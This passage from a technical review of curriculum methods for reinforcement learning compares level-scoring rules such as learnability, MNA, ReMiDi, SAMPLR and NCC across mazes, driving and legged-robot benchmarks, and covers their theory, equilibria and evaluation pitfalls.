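The last step uses fresh attempts because an agent may do badly on some levels only by chance. The measure closely follows conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst part of a distribution. With α at 100, it is the ordinary average. With a small α, it comes close to a test of worst-case regret, since regret on a solvable level is the failure rate. But it covers only levels that the random generator produces, so the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin could still score well.

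In single-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar average success rates, but on the worst levels SFL clearly beat domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL over a wide range of α. With four robots sharing a map, PLR and ACCEL did not beat domain randomization, and SFL beat all three. In the grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed tests, and SFL had an advantage only on the worst levels. That advantage disappeared on mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60, where domain randomization was competitive. SFL also beat PLR and domain randomization in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world in which the rules and goals change from task to task.

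Two further experiments suggest that the scores caused the difference. Replacing MaxMC with learnability inside PLR and ACCEL improved both methods. The second experiment used an oracle that scored levels by the failure rate, 1 − p, and sampled only solvable levels. It was the only other method to match SFL in single-robot JaxNav, both on the worst levels and on the hand-designed tests. The oracle's score is close to true regret, so regret seems to be a good training signal when the adversary can measure it. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the oracle did poorly because it favoured impossible ones.

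Much of SFL's advantage comes from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves, and the exact shape of the learnability curve matters less. A version that gave equal scores to all levels with success rates strictly between 0 and 1 did worse than SFL but beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav. A version that gave the highest scores to levels the agent rarely solved, which approximates regret on all levels it has solved at least once, equalled SFL in JaxNav but struggled in XLand-Minigrid.

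Other researchers soon adopted the score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses it to choose which levels a language model should rewrite into new ones.

### What MNA and TRACED added

Mead and colleagues compared the scores by training agents with each one and testing them on human-designed levels. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over eight runs, for ordinary mazes, the mazes that require a key, and Sokoban.

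| Method | Score | Mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | None | 76 | 52 | 0 |
| SFL | Learnability | 88 | 68 | 2 |
| PLR | Positive value loss | 75 | 3 | 13 |
| PLR | MaxMC | 83 | 29 | 36 |
| PLR | MNA | 92 | 84 | 36 |
| ACCEL | Positive value loss | 87 | 45 | 16 |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 86 | 72 | 51 |
| ACCEL | MNA | 91 | 90 | 21 |

In the key mazes, PLR with either of the older scores did much worse than training on random levels. The agent rarely does better than the critic predicts in a maze that requires the key, so the older scores were low for the mazes that the agent most needed. MNA is high when the agent does worse than predicted, so it picked out these mazes. SFL did better than random levels but worse than MNA, and Mead and colleagues suggest that the outcome of an episode alone carries too little information when a few levels require an extra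 skill.

Sokoban reverses part of this ranking. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and many of the rest are probably hard. Mead and colleagues suspect that a preference for easier levels is useful there, which would explain why MaxMC beat MNA when combined with ACCEL. SFL can recognize levels of medium difficulty, but agents trained with it solved almost nothing, perhaps because random sampling produced so few such levels. No score in the table is best in every environment, and the right choice seems to depend on how hard the generator's levels are for the agent.

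The older scores did worst as targets for a trained adversary. When Mead and colleagues trained DEGen's level builder to maximize positive value loss or MaxMC, the resulting agents did no better than agents trained on random levels, and usually did worse. With MNA, the same builder produced agents that clearly beat those trained on random levels. Accuracy matters more for an adversary that builds levels than for one that selects them, because a replay method can only choose among the levels it is given, while a trained builder can learn to build levels whose regret the score overestimates.

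Cho and colleagues built TRACED on top of ACCEL and trained it for 10,000 updates. On 12 test mazes, its agents averaged a 66% success rate, compared with 54% for ACCEL after the same number of updates and 60% after twice as many. On six terrains for the two-legged walker, TRACED's average return was 90, compared with 50 for ACCEL after the same number of updates and 63 after twice as many. The extra prediction network added about 6% to the training time in the mazes. In three shorter runs on the four-robot version of JaxNav, TRACED did about as well as SFL without the extra episodes that SFL needs to measure success rates.

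The reason TRACED works is less clear. Removing the prediction error lowered the success rate in the mazes from 70% to 40% in one set of runs and to 60% in another. Removing co-learnability lowered it to 65% in the first set and 50% in the second. Both parts seem to help, but which one matters more differs between the two sets.

Cho and colleagues also give a theorem that adding the prediction error tightens the bound on the error in the regret estimate. This doesn't follow from their argument, which shows only that the prediction error, suitably scaled, is an upper limit on how far mistakes in the learned model can distort the estimate of future value. The actual distortion may be much smaller, or zero, and adding the full limit would then push the estimate above the true regret. Prediction error may instead help because unpredictable levels tend to be complex or unfamiliar, and such levels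 are good to train on. If so, the score should work less well where the environment itself is random, which Cho and colleagues acknowledge.

### Does learnability still aim at minimax regret?

The equilibrium theorems for PAIRED and robust PLR assume an adversary that maximizes true regret. Learnability is a different objective, and *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts regret-based and success-based scores in separate categories. The two are closely related, though. On a success-or-failure task, regret is 1 − p on a solvable level and 0 on an unsolvable one, so in both cases

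learnability = p × regret

Learnability is regret weighted by the agent's chance of success. The weighting removes the need to know which levels are solvable, but it also allows equilibria with high regret. Suppose the mouse always finds the cheese when it is in the top-left corner and always fails when it is anywhere else. Every maze then has a learnability of zero, so an adversary that presents only mazes with the cheese in the corner can't gain by switching. The mouse can't gain either, because it already solves every maze it sees. This is a Nash equilibrium with a worst-case regret of 1, whereas an adversary that maximized true regret would move the cheese out of the corner.

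The two players' interests are also no longer opposed when the adversary maximizes learnability instead of regret. If the mouse's success rate on a maze rises from 10% to 50%, its regret falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but learnability rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so both the mouse and the adversary benefit. Monette and colleagues' convergence proof depends on opposed interests. Their algorithm, NCC, adjusts the agent and the probabilities of a fixed set of levels at the same time, with much larger steps for the probabilities. They prove that, for regret, NCC reaches a point where neither side can do noticeably better through small changes, a stronger result than in earlier work. They leave learnability to future work, so the proof doesn't cover the practical version of NCC, which uses their generalized learnability score. That version beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

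However, an adversary can't maximize regret if it can't measure it. Positive value loss, MaxMC and MNA are called regret estimates, but they also give a score of zero to solvable levels that the agent never solves. Training with positive value loss or MaxMC led to worse results than training with learnability on the levels where agents did worst. *PACE* argues that high regret may also be a poor guide to what an agent can learn next, because regret reflects what an environment could teach in theory and tends to select levels beyond the agent's current ability.

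Learnability can also lead to low regret. If the agent solves every solvable level at least a share *c* of the time, and no level has learnability above *m*, its worst-case regret is at most *m*/*c*. For example, with a success rate of at least 10% on every solvable level and a maximum learnability of 0.01, regret is at most 0.1. Training on learnable levels lowers *m*, but the method does not guarantee *c*, which has to come from exploration or from skills that carry over from easier levels to harder ones.

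Learnability can therefore identify high-regret levels only if the agent sometimes solves them. Suppose one maze in 1,000 has the cheese outside the corner, and SFL tests 5,000 random mazes and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. About five of the tested mazes will have the cheese outside the corner. If the mouse that prefers the corner succeeds in a fifth of its attempts at these mazes and has mastered all the others, these mazes get the highest scores and make up about 5% of the buffer, 50 times their share among random mazes. If the mouse never solves them, they score the same as the mazes it has mastered, and SFL gives them no extra weight.

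## What to do when the agent cannot see which level it is in

Unlike the mouse, which sees the whole maze, many agents see only part of their environment. For example, a car's camera may not show black ice on the road. If two levels look the same to an agent, it has to behave the same way in both, even when the best actions differ. An adversary that maximizes regret can then keep choosing levels where the agent has nothing left to learn. It can also mislead the agent about how common hidden conditions such as black ice are.

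### Regret that no policy can remove

Suppose the mouse stands at a fork. A hidden coin toss has placed a reward of 1 on the left or the right, with nothing on the other side, so there are two levels that look identical to the mouse. If the mouse goes left with probability *p*, its regret is 1 − *p* when the reward is on the left and *p* when it is on the right. The larger of the two is lowest at *p* = 1/2, where both are 0.5. This remaining 0.5 is irreducible regret. It arises because regret compares the mouse with the best policy for each level separately, which always goes to the correct side.

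Abdel Sadek and colleagues separate the two sources of regret when they extend their analysis of goal misgeneralization to levels that the agent sees only partly:

expected regret = (best average return of any single policy − agent's average return) + irreducible regret

Irreducible regret depends on how often each level occurs. If the reward is on the left 90% of the time, the best single policy always goes left and earns 0.9 on average, so the irreducible regret is 0.1. If the reward is equally likely to be on either side, the irreducible regret is 0.5. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore presents the two levels equally often, whatever their real odds are.

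*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that hidden information causes no irreducible regret if one action is best in every situation the agent might be in. For example, if the mouse can't see whether a distant passage is blocked, but going left is the fastest way to the cheese in either case, not knowing doesn't add to its regret.

### How training gets stuck

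Suppose the adversary can also present an ordinary maze that the mouse can easily tell apart from the fork. The mouse earns 0.6 there out of a possible 1, so its regret is 0.4, all of which further training could remove. The adversary gets 0.5 from the forks and only 0.4 from the maze, so it presents only forks. The mouse can't do any better on the forks and never practises the maze.

Neither player can gain by changing its strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the mouse already has a minimax regret policy. Its worst-case regret would still be 0.5 if it solved the maze perfectly, so the two policies are equally good under the minimax regret rule. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this problem regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

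Monette and colleagues cite regret stagnation as one reason to score levels by learnability instead. The score is meant only for deterministic environments, and outside them it can favour the fork too. If the mouse solves the maze in 60% of attempts, the maze has a learnability of 0.24. If the coin is tossed again before every attempt, the mouse succeeds at the fork half the time whatever it does, so the fork's learnability stays at its maximum of 0.25.

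Another option is to make the adversary spread its choices over more levels. Monette and colleagues reward their adversary for choosing varied levels, and their convergence proof requires the adversary to give every level some minimum probability. The mouse would then see the maze occasionally. Beukman and colleagues accept that such measures can help, but point out that the agent would still spend much of its training on levels from which it can learn nothing more.

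### Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret

Beukman and colleagues' solution is to keep the agent's behaviour on the levels with the highest regret and then apply minimax regret again to the remaining levels. Their definition uses trajectories, where a trajectory is everything the agent has observed and done so far in an episode. Given a policy π and a set of levels Θ′, they define a refined game with these rules:

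- The agent must act like π on every trajectory that π could produce on a level in Θ′. On all other trajectories, it can act however it likes.
- The adversary chooses among the levels outside Θ′ and receives the agent's regret as its payoff.

The procedure starts with an equilibrium of the ordinary game. Θ′ initially contains the levels that the adversary presents in that equilibrium. Each round solves the refined game, which gives a new policy and a new adversary, and then adds the new adversary's levels to Θ′. Once Θ′ contains every level, the resulting policy is a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret (BLP) policy.

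In the example, the first round fixes the mouse's behaviour at the fork, where it chooses each side half the time. In the second round the mouse practises only the maze, and its regret there falls from 0.4 to 0, while its worst-case regret stays at 0.5.

Beukman and colleagues proved that each round leaves regret unchanged on the earlier levels, because the agent behaves identically there. The worst regret on the remaining levels can't increase, because the agent can always keep its old policy. Every round therefore ends with a minimax regret policy. They also proved that a BLP policy's actions are optimal for some set of beliefs about which level the agent is in, updated by Bayes' rule as it observes more.

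A BLP policy doesn't always have the lowest possible regret on the later levels. Suppose a third fork looks the same as the other two but always has a reward of 0.6 on the left. The mouse still has to choose at random there, which gives it a regret of 0.3. Going left more often would reduce that regret but raise its worst-case regret on the original forks above 0.5.

Beukman and colleagues give an example in which applying minimax regret afresh after each observation goes badly wrong. An agent in either level A or level B sees a signal that is right 99% of the time, then must bet $100 on which level it is in. Always following the signal earns $98 on average in either level, so the regret is only 2. But both levels are still possible after the signal, and minimax regret reapplied then ignores how likely each one is. The agent would therefore toss a coin, which has a regret of 100 in either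 level. BLP avoids this because it changes behaviour only on trajectories that never occurred in earlier rounds.

### The ReMiDi algorithm

Beukman and colleagues turned this definition into an algorithm called ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions):

1. Train a policy and an adversary against each other until they reach equilibrium, then store both.
2. Start a new policy and a new adversary.
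3. On each level, let the agent follow the stored policies as long as its trajectory could have come from an earlier adversary's levels. After that, it follows the new policy.
4. Update the new policy and adversary only on trajectories that could not have come from those earlier levels.
5. At equilibrium, store the new pair and return to step 2, until the adversaries have covered every level.

The tested version takes several shortcuts. It trains one network and fills a series of level buffers, using robust PLR for a fixed number of updates on each buffer. To check whether a new level is distinguishable, it repeats the agent's actions on the levels in earlier buffers and compares the observations. It rejects the new level if the whole trajectory matches one from an earlier level. If only part matches, it trains on the part that differs. It doesn't return to earlier buffers, so the network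 could forget what it learned from them.

### Results on levels with hidden information

Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with robust PLR and with an adversary that minimizes return. They used exact regret wherever they could compute it, so that estimation errors would not affect the test.

The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. When the agent can see which lever is correct, it gets 1 for pulling that lever and −1 for any other. When the answer is hidden, the rewards are 10 and −10, and guessing at random has a regret of about 19.7. Regret on a visible level can never exceed 2, so an agent could get every visible level wrong and still satisfy minimax regret.

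Robust PLR trained almost entirely on the hidden levels. On those levels, both PLR and ReMiDi found the correct lever about 1.6% of the time, the best that guessing can do. On the visible levels, the ReMiDi agent was always right, while the PLR agent was effectively guessing.

In another experiment, half the randomly generated levels were ordinary mazes and half were T-shaped mazes with an invisible goal to the left or right. The T-mazes had an unavoidable regret of 1, more than any ordinary maze could have. Robust PLR trained almost exclusively on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and did better. ReMiDi also did better when the adversary could blank out the agent's observations, although the robust PLR agent still solved many of the test mazes after training almost entirely with its observations blanked out.

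The last experiment involved simulated robots. On some levels, the robot had to walk forward despite disturbances to its movements. On others, it had to guess the sign of one action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table gives the average return over ten training runs for walking without disturbances.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
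| Return-minimizing adversary | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to have high irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that such regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. This may be because one policy can do well on all the levels in those benchmarks, or because inaccurate regret estimates keep the adversary from settling on the worst ones. More recent evidence suggests that exact regret often works well. In the grid mazes, Monette and colleagues' algorithm did best on the hardest solvable levels when it used exact regret. The ReMiDi comparison also leaves out domain randomization, which would have drawn an ordinary maze half the time and so would not have got stuck on T-mazes.

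ReMiDi requires a way to determine which levels could have produced a given trajectory, but not how common each level is. In a deterministic simulator, repeating the agent's actions is enough. In a stochastic one, the designer would have to include the random seed in the level or train a model to estimate how likely each trajectory is. ReMiDi also has to solve a series of games instead of one, and in theory it may need as many rounds as there are levels. In the experiments, it used between two and four buffers.

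### How the adversary distorts the odds

Suppose the reward at the fork is really on the left 90% of the time. A mouse that always goes left earns 0.9 on average, but the minimax regret mouse earns only 0.5. The adversary puts the reward on each side equally often, so the mouse never learns the real odds. ReMiDi doesn't change this, because it keeps the mouse's behaviour at the fork.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied this problem. An agent that has seen trajectory τ should judge how likely each level θ is by Bayes' rule:

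P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) · P(τ | θ)

The adversary changes P(θ), the frequency of each level, so the agent learns to act on the wrong beliefs. Suppose 5% of roads are icy and a slight wobble is twice as likely on ice. After a wobble, the chance of ice is about 10%. If the adversary makes half the training roads icy, that chance rises to 67%, and the agent may learn to drive too slowly in good weather. The distortion is harmless if the trajectory reveals the hidden fact with certainty, because the fact's prior probability then no longer matters.

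The simplest remedy is to let the adversary choose only the visible features of a level and draw the hidden ones from their real distribution. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. However, the adversary can then no longer give the agent extra practice in rare conditions such as ice.

### How SAMPLR corrects the odds

Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), lets the adversary choose icy roads but trains the agent as if ice were as common as it really is. In their racing experiment, each step of a replayed level works as follows:

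1. The system calculates how likely ice is on the rest of the track, given its real frequency and what the car has encountered so far.
2. A second simulator copies the car's exact physical state and redraws the ice on the tiles ahead according to those odds.
3. The agent chooses an action, and the second simulator works out the resulting reward and next state.
4. The algorithm updates the policy using this simulated outcome, while the episode continues on the original icy track.

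On average, about 6% of tiles in the real distribution were icy, though the rate varied between tracks. If the car has crossed five icy tiles and five dry ones, the expected rate for the rest of the track rises to 6/26, or about 23%. The agent therefore practises driving on very icy tracks but still learns the right amount of caution for what it has seen.

In theory, a policy trained to the optimum in this way makes the best decisions under the real odds in every situation that occurs in training. Jiang and colleagues also proved that, at an approximate equilibrium, SAMPLR's policy is within ε of the best on the situations that arise in each level, with the hidden facts still weighted by their real odds. The adversary looks for the levels where the shortfall is largest, so if the shortfall is at most ε there, it is at most ε everywhere. Ordinary training on the real distribution, by contrast,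 may produce a policy that is within ε of the best on average but does much worse on rare levels.

### Choosing fruit and driving on ice

In the first experiment, the agent had to get through up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors on the way, and then eat an apple or a banana. The apple was correct 70% of the time and the banana 30%. A correct apple gave a reward of 3 and a correct banana gave 10, so always choosing the banana earns 3.0 on average and always choosing the apple earns 2.1.

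The minimax regret policy instead chooses the apple with probability 3/13, which limits worst-case regret to about 2.3 but gives an average return of only about 2.8. The matching adversary makes the apple correct in 10/13 of the levels. In practice, Robust PLR kept switching which fruit was usually correct instead of settling on this equilibrium. Its agent did worse than one trained with domain randomization, which reached an average return of about 1.0.

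Naive grounding solved the problem in this task. It fixed the apple's frequency at 70% but still let PLR choose the room layouts, and the agent learned to pick the banana and get through more rooms. SAMPLR is equivalent to naive grounding here because the hidden fact affects only the final reward.

The racing experiment shows what SAMPLR adds. The car couldn't see the ice and could neither accelerate nor brake on it. The agents trained on random tracks and then drove on the Formula 1 tracks used in earlier tests. The table gives their average returns over ten training runs.

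| Share of icy tiles | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding under the real distribution and better on icier tracks, with statistically significant gains at 40% and above. Robust PLR did worst in every row. It showed the agent less ice than domain randomization did, so too much caution about ice does not explain the result. Jiang and colleagues suggest that tracks without ice allow higher returns and therefore leave more room for regret.

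SAMPLR needs the real distribution of the hidden facts and a simulator that it can reset to any state. A training run took 42 hours, compared with 24 for each of the other methods. The experiment used a perfect second simulator and exact probabilities, so it doesn't show how well SAMPLR would work with learned substitutes. Jiang and colleagues warn that a biased estimate of the real distribution would carry over into the policy, for example if it misrepresented the demographics of a system's users.

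SAMPLR also assumes that every level that can occur in reality has some chance of appearing in training. Beukman and colleagues object that an adversary may present only levels with irreducible regret. If the coin at the fork is fair, correcting its odds changes nothing, and the mouse may still never practise the maze.

### When the adversary breaks a clue

Changing a level can also destroy the link between a visible clue and a hidden fact. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) demonstrate this in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* with a version of Sokoban in which the box's colour changes at random. Pushing the box onto the target gives a reward of 10 when the box is yellow and −10 when it is blue. The box is blue three-quarters of the time. The colour does not affect the reward, but a hidden variable determines both, so the agent can use the colour to decide when to push.

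If the training system paints the box yellow permanently, the hidden variable still changes but the agent can no longer tell when. Pushing now earns −5 on average, so the agent learns never to push, even though pushing a yellow box is the right choice in the real game. About 69% of the levels that PLR produced had this kind of broken clue, and agents trained on them failed to learn the task.

Li and colleagues use a causal diagram, which shows how variables influence one another, to work out what a training system can safely change. In this game, the system can move the agent and the box but must not change the colour. With this restriction, PLR and three other methods trained agents that solved the task and outperformed agents trained directly on the real game.

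This remedy requires less information than SAMPLR, because the designer needs to know only what influences what, not how often each hidden fact occurs. But an incomplete or incorrect diagram could allow harmful changes. As with naive grounding, the training system must also give up control of some features, even if changing them would give the agent useful practice.

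## Checking whether regret-based training beats simpler curricula

Agents trained with domain randomization never solved the Labyrinth maze in Dennis and colleagues' 2020 experiments, but such agents solved it about half the time in a 2026 comparison. Some of that gap may come from differences in how researchers count the amount of training, choose test levels and average the results.

### Counting every step

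The original ACCEL comparison gave methods the same number of policy updates, which doesn't count the episodes used only for scoring levels. Researchers can instead match simulation steps, which counts those episodes, or computing time, which depends on the simulator. Rutherford and colleagues matched computing time with ACCEL in single-robot JaxNav by giving their own method fewer updates.

Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) pointed out in *JaxUED* that older code undercounted the training steps of two UED methods. PAIRED's count covered only the protagonist and left out the antagonist's training. ACCEL's count treated a replay and the scoring of its edited copies as one round, so ACCEL ran for more steps than its rivals. Coward and colleagues counted every step the agents took and gave each method about 246 million. Domain randomization then did about as well as the best UED methods in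 mazes with up to 60 walls, and clearly better than all of them in mazes with up to 25.

Coward and colleagues also changed the domain randomization baseline. Older code ran it through the same loop as PLR, which moves to a new batch of levels after a fixed number of steps and loses any episode still in progress. Their code lets the agent finish each episode. Even with the older, more generous counting, ACCEL's success rate in their code was 72% against 69% for domain randomization, compared with 75% and 62% in the original code. A weak baseline may therefore explain part of the advantage in earlier papers.

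### Test levels, seeds and the worst quarter

Tests on random levels from the training generator show whether the agent learned what it practised, while tests on structured levels that no method trained on show whether the skill carries over. Methods can rank differently on the two. Each method also needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, because one lucky run can make a poor method look good.

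An average can still hide the failures that minimax regret is supposed to prevent, which is why Rutherford and colleagues reported success on each agent's worst levels, measured with fresh attempts. Gilewicz and colleagues worked out how much reusing the old attempts would distort the figure. They simulated 2,000 levels that an agent solves exactly half the time, with four attempts at each. By luck alone, the agent fails all four attempts on 1/16 of the levels and succeeds once on another 4/16. The "worst" quarter therefore consists of the 6.25% of levels with no successes and 18.75% with one:

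(6.25 × 0 + 18.75 × 0.25) / 25 ≈ 0.19

All the levels are equally hard, so the figure should be 0.5, but it is 0.19. To avoid this error, Gilewicz and colleagues rank the levels on one set of four attempts, measure success on a second set, then swap the two sets and average the results. This gives 0.49 in the same simulation. The error can also distort comparisons between agents, because it is large for an agent that succeeds unpredictably and absent for one that gets the same result on every attempt at a given level.

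### Fourteen curricula on five robots

In October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues applied these rules to five simulated four-legged robots: W01-TEK, built at a university in Wrocław, Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, and Boston Dynamics' Spot. They trained each robot with 14 curricula, using five seeds per curriculum, for a total of 350 runs. Each run lasted 300 million steps for W01-TEK and about a billion for the others. All runs used the same learning algorithm.

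A level is a patch of terrain with eight adjustable features, such as the slope, the height of the stairs and the width of the gaps. Shrinking all eight towards their values on flat ground makes the level easier. The policy can't see the terrain. It succeeds if the robot travels a set distance without falling.

One of the curricula comes from everyday practice in robotics and uses no regret estimate or level buffer. It gives each group of 32 simulated robots one terrain, at a difficulty between 0 and 10. The group moves up a step when at least half its robots succeed, and down a step when they cover less than half the assigned distance.

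The researchers tested each robot on four sets of levels: random terrain at a quarter, half and full difficulty, and structured terrain that no method trained on. That makes 20 comparisons. In each, the "top group" contains the method with the best average and all those not significantly below it. The table shows how many top groups include each method, and its success rates (%) for the Go1 robot on quarter-difficulty random terrain and on structured terrain.

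| Curriculum | Top groups | Go1, mild | Go1, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics terrain curriculum | 13 | 62.3 | 45.8 |
| ACCEL | 11 | 53.7 | 45.1 |
| ACCEL, scored by recent change in return | 7 | 64.0 | 40.4 |
| Random terrain of mixed difficulty | 7 | 61.2 | 42.5 |
| PAIRED with two-way cloning | 7 | 24.6 | 21.1 |
| ACCEL with edits that enlarge features | 5 | 49.4 | 42.2 |
| Robust PLR, scored by learnability | 5 | 45.1 | 40.5 |
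| ACCEL's edits with PAIRED's regret estimate | 5 | 33.3 | 40.7 |
| Easy random terrain | 4 | 61.6 | 38.6 |
| ACCEL with enlarging edits and learnability | 4 | 57.0 | 41.4 |
| PAIRED | 1 | 28.9 | 37.3 |
| Robust PLR | 0 | 45.9 | 38.3 |
| Domain randomization at full difficulty | 0 | 34.9 | 30.2 |
| PAIRED with one-way cloning | 0 | 29.5 | 37.2 |

PAIRED reached the top group only on Spot's mild terrain, where all fourteen methods scored between 14.1% and 17.9%. The step budget didn't count the steps taken by PAIRED's antagonist, so PAIRED simulated twice as many steps as the other methods and took nearly twice as long. Counting those steps would have made its results look worse. Two-way cloning gave the best results on every set of Spot's levels but left Go2 almost unable to walk, with a success rate of 0.2% on mild terrain.

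The robotics curriculum also adapts its levels to the agent's performance, so its success is not evidence against adaptive curricula. It suggests that a designer who already knows what makes a level hard may not need to estimate regret. Mazes and many other environments have no ready-made scale of difficulty.

### How much easy levels explain

The two controls, easy random terrain and random terrain of mixed difficulty, use no selection. On Go1's mild terrain, both beat domain randomization at full difficulty by more than 26 percentage points. Robust PLR, which adds selection to the same full-difficulty generator, beat domain randomization by only 11 points. It gained about 13 points on Barkour but showed no significant improvement on the other three robots.

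Easy training also helped on hard terrain, so practice on levels like the test does not fully explain the controls' success. On Go1's full-difficulty levels, agents trained on easy terrain succeeded in 13.2% of attempts, compared with 3.9% for agents trained on those levels. A robot that falls immediately learns little about walking, even if it trains on the test terrain. On the worst quarter of Go1's mild levels, success was also highest after easy training, at 60%, compared with 50% after ACCEL and 27% after domain randomization.

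On the new terrain, ACCEL's lead over training on random terrain is smaller when the random terrain mixes difficulties than when it is all easy. On Go1, ACCEL led easy terrain by 6.5 points but mixed terrain by only 2.6. On Barkour, its lead fell from 10 points to about 4, and on W01-TEK, mixed terrain did slightly better than ACCEL. Selecting and editing levels still seems to help on four robots, though less than a comparison with plain domain randomization would suggest.

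### Limits of the benchmark

Gilewicz and colleagues set the ranges of the terrain features so that random levels would suit W01-TEK. No method solved more than 5% of full-difficulty levels on Go2, Barkour or Spot. When most generated levels are too hard, training on easy levels has a large advantage, which better-tuned ranges might shrink. Go1 also had little room to improve on mild terrain, because some commands make the robot turn, and even a robot that followed every command perfectly would cover the required distance only about 70% of the time.

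On Go1 and Barkour, performance was still rising when training ended. Robust PLR and ACCEL use a fifth to a quarter of their steps for scoring, so they had made fewer updates by then and might catch up in longer runs. Their scores came from positive value loss, one of the weaker regret estimates, so the study doesn't show what accurate regret would achieve. The study also only approximated Rutherford and colleagues' method, using a PLR buffer instead of periodically testing a large batch of levels.

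With five seeds per method, a top group can include a method that looks much worse than one outside it. On W01-TEK's mild terrain, PAIRED with two-way cloning averaged 70.3% but was in the top group because its runs varied so much that the test couldn't distinguish it from the best method. Training on easy random terrain averaged 90.2% with little variation and was not in the group. The researchers also made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some differences are probably due to chance.

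### Why an equilibrium guarantee needs convergence

These weak results for PAIRED and robust PLR don't contradict the theorems behind them, which describe only what happens if training reaches an equilibrium. In the earlier choice between the careful and habit policies, the agent's best mixture follows careful with probability 5/9, and the adversary's best mixture presents the easy maze with probability 5/9. If the current probabilities are *p* and *q*, the expected regret is

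4pq + 5(1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose both sides repeatedly take small steps that improve their own result. The agent lowers *p* whenever *q* is above 5/9 and raises it whenever *q* is below. The adversary raises *q* whenever *p* is above 5/9 and lowers it whenever *p* is below. As a result, *p* and *q* circle the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.01, each circuit takes about 70 steps and ends about a third further from the equilibrium than it began. The theorem correctly describes the game's only equilibrium, but the agent never reaches it.

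Neural networks make this harder still. Monette and colleagues point out that Dennis and colleagues' proof treats the game as a table of payoffs with a finite list of policies. In practice, both players adjust network weights, and regret as a function of those weights has many local optima for each player. Little theory covers such games, and Monette and colleagues think PAIRED is unlikely to converge. Cho and colleagues attribute PAIRED's difficulties to the shifting mix of levels and the many dimensions of the level space.

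### A game with a convergence proof

Monette and colleagues made the adversary's side of the game simpler. Instead of a network that builds levels, their adversary is a list of probabilities, one for each level in a fixed set. The agent minimizes and the adversary maximizes

f(x, y) = Σᵢ yᵢ · s(π_x, θᵢ) + α · H(y)

Here *x* is the weights of the policy network, *yᵢ* is the probability of level θᵢ, and *s* is the policy's score on that level, such as its regret. H(y) = −Σᵢ yᵢ ln yᵢ is the entropy of these probabilities, which is highest when all levels are equally likely, and α sets how much it counts. The entropy term keeps the adversary from putting all the probability on a single level and ensures that exactly one choice of *y* is best for any given policy.

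Entropy also damps the circling. If α is 1 in the two-maze game, the same small steps spiral inwards and settle at *p* ≈ 0.58 instead of 0.56, which raises the worst-case regret from about 2.2 to 2.3.

Their algorithm, NCC (nonconvex-concave optimization), repeats four steps:

1. Draw training levels according to the adversary's probabilities.
2. Score the current policy on every level in the set.
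3. Improve the policy with one small gradient step on the drawn levels.
4. Raise the probabilities of high-scoring levels, add the pull of the entropy term, and adjust the list so that it sums to 1.

The adversary takes much larger steps than the agent, so the adversary stays close to its best list. The agent in effect reduces its worst-case score.

The convergence theorem needs several assumptions:

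- The number of levels, the length of episodes and the size of rewards are all limited.
- The policy changes smoothly with the network's weights and gives every action some minimum probability.
- The adversary gives every level some minimum probability.
- The players' interests are opposed, so the score must be regret or negative return.

For any small ε, the algorithm then finds a policy where

‖∇ₓ max over y of f(x, y)‖ < ε

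so no small change to the weights would reduce the worst-case objective by much. The number of iterations is at most of the order of

Δℓ³/(α²ε²) + ℓ³/(αε⁴)

where Δ is how far the objective starts above its final value and ℓ limits how sharply the objective can bend. Halving ε multiplies the second term by 16. Because ℓ can grow with the square of the episode length, doubling that length can multiply the limit by as much as 64. The formula establishes that training converges but is of little use for predicting how long it takes.

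A policy can have a nearly flat slope and still perform poorly. A mouse that has learned to run to the corner may almost never reach cheese anywhere else, so small changes to its weights bring almost no extra reward, and training could stop there without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also guarantees only that some policy reached during training meets the condition, and that may not be the final policy.

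Because of the entropy term, even the best solution to the modified game can also have a worst-case regret up to α ln *N* above the true minimum, where *N* is the number of levels. The maze experiments with regret used 4,000 levels and an α of about 0.03, which allows a gap of roughly 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### NCC in practice

The version that Monette and colleagues recommend breaks most of the proof's assumptions. It replaces the simple gradient step with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it can swap low-scoring levels for new ones during training. They made these changes because the version that matches the proof performed worse. In XLand-Minigrid, the grid world with changing rules, they also set α to zero, which removes the term that the proof relies on.

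Where exact regret was unavailable, NCC did best with a version of learnability for tasks with more than two outcomes:

score = σ_θ · N(μ_θ | μ, σ²)

Here μ_θ and σ_θ are the mean and standard deviation of the agent's returns on level θ. The second factor is a bell curve centred on μ, the average over all levels in the buffer, with variance σ². It lowers the score of levels that are unusually easy or hard for the agent, because returns in some environments vary most on levels where the agent does very badly.

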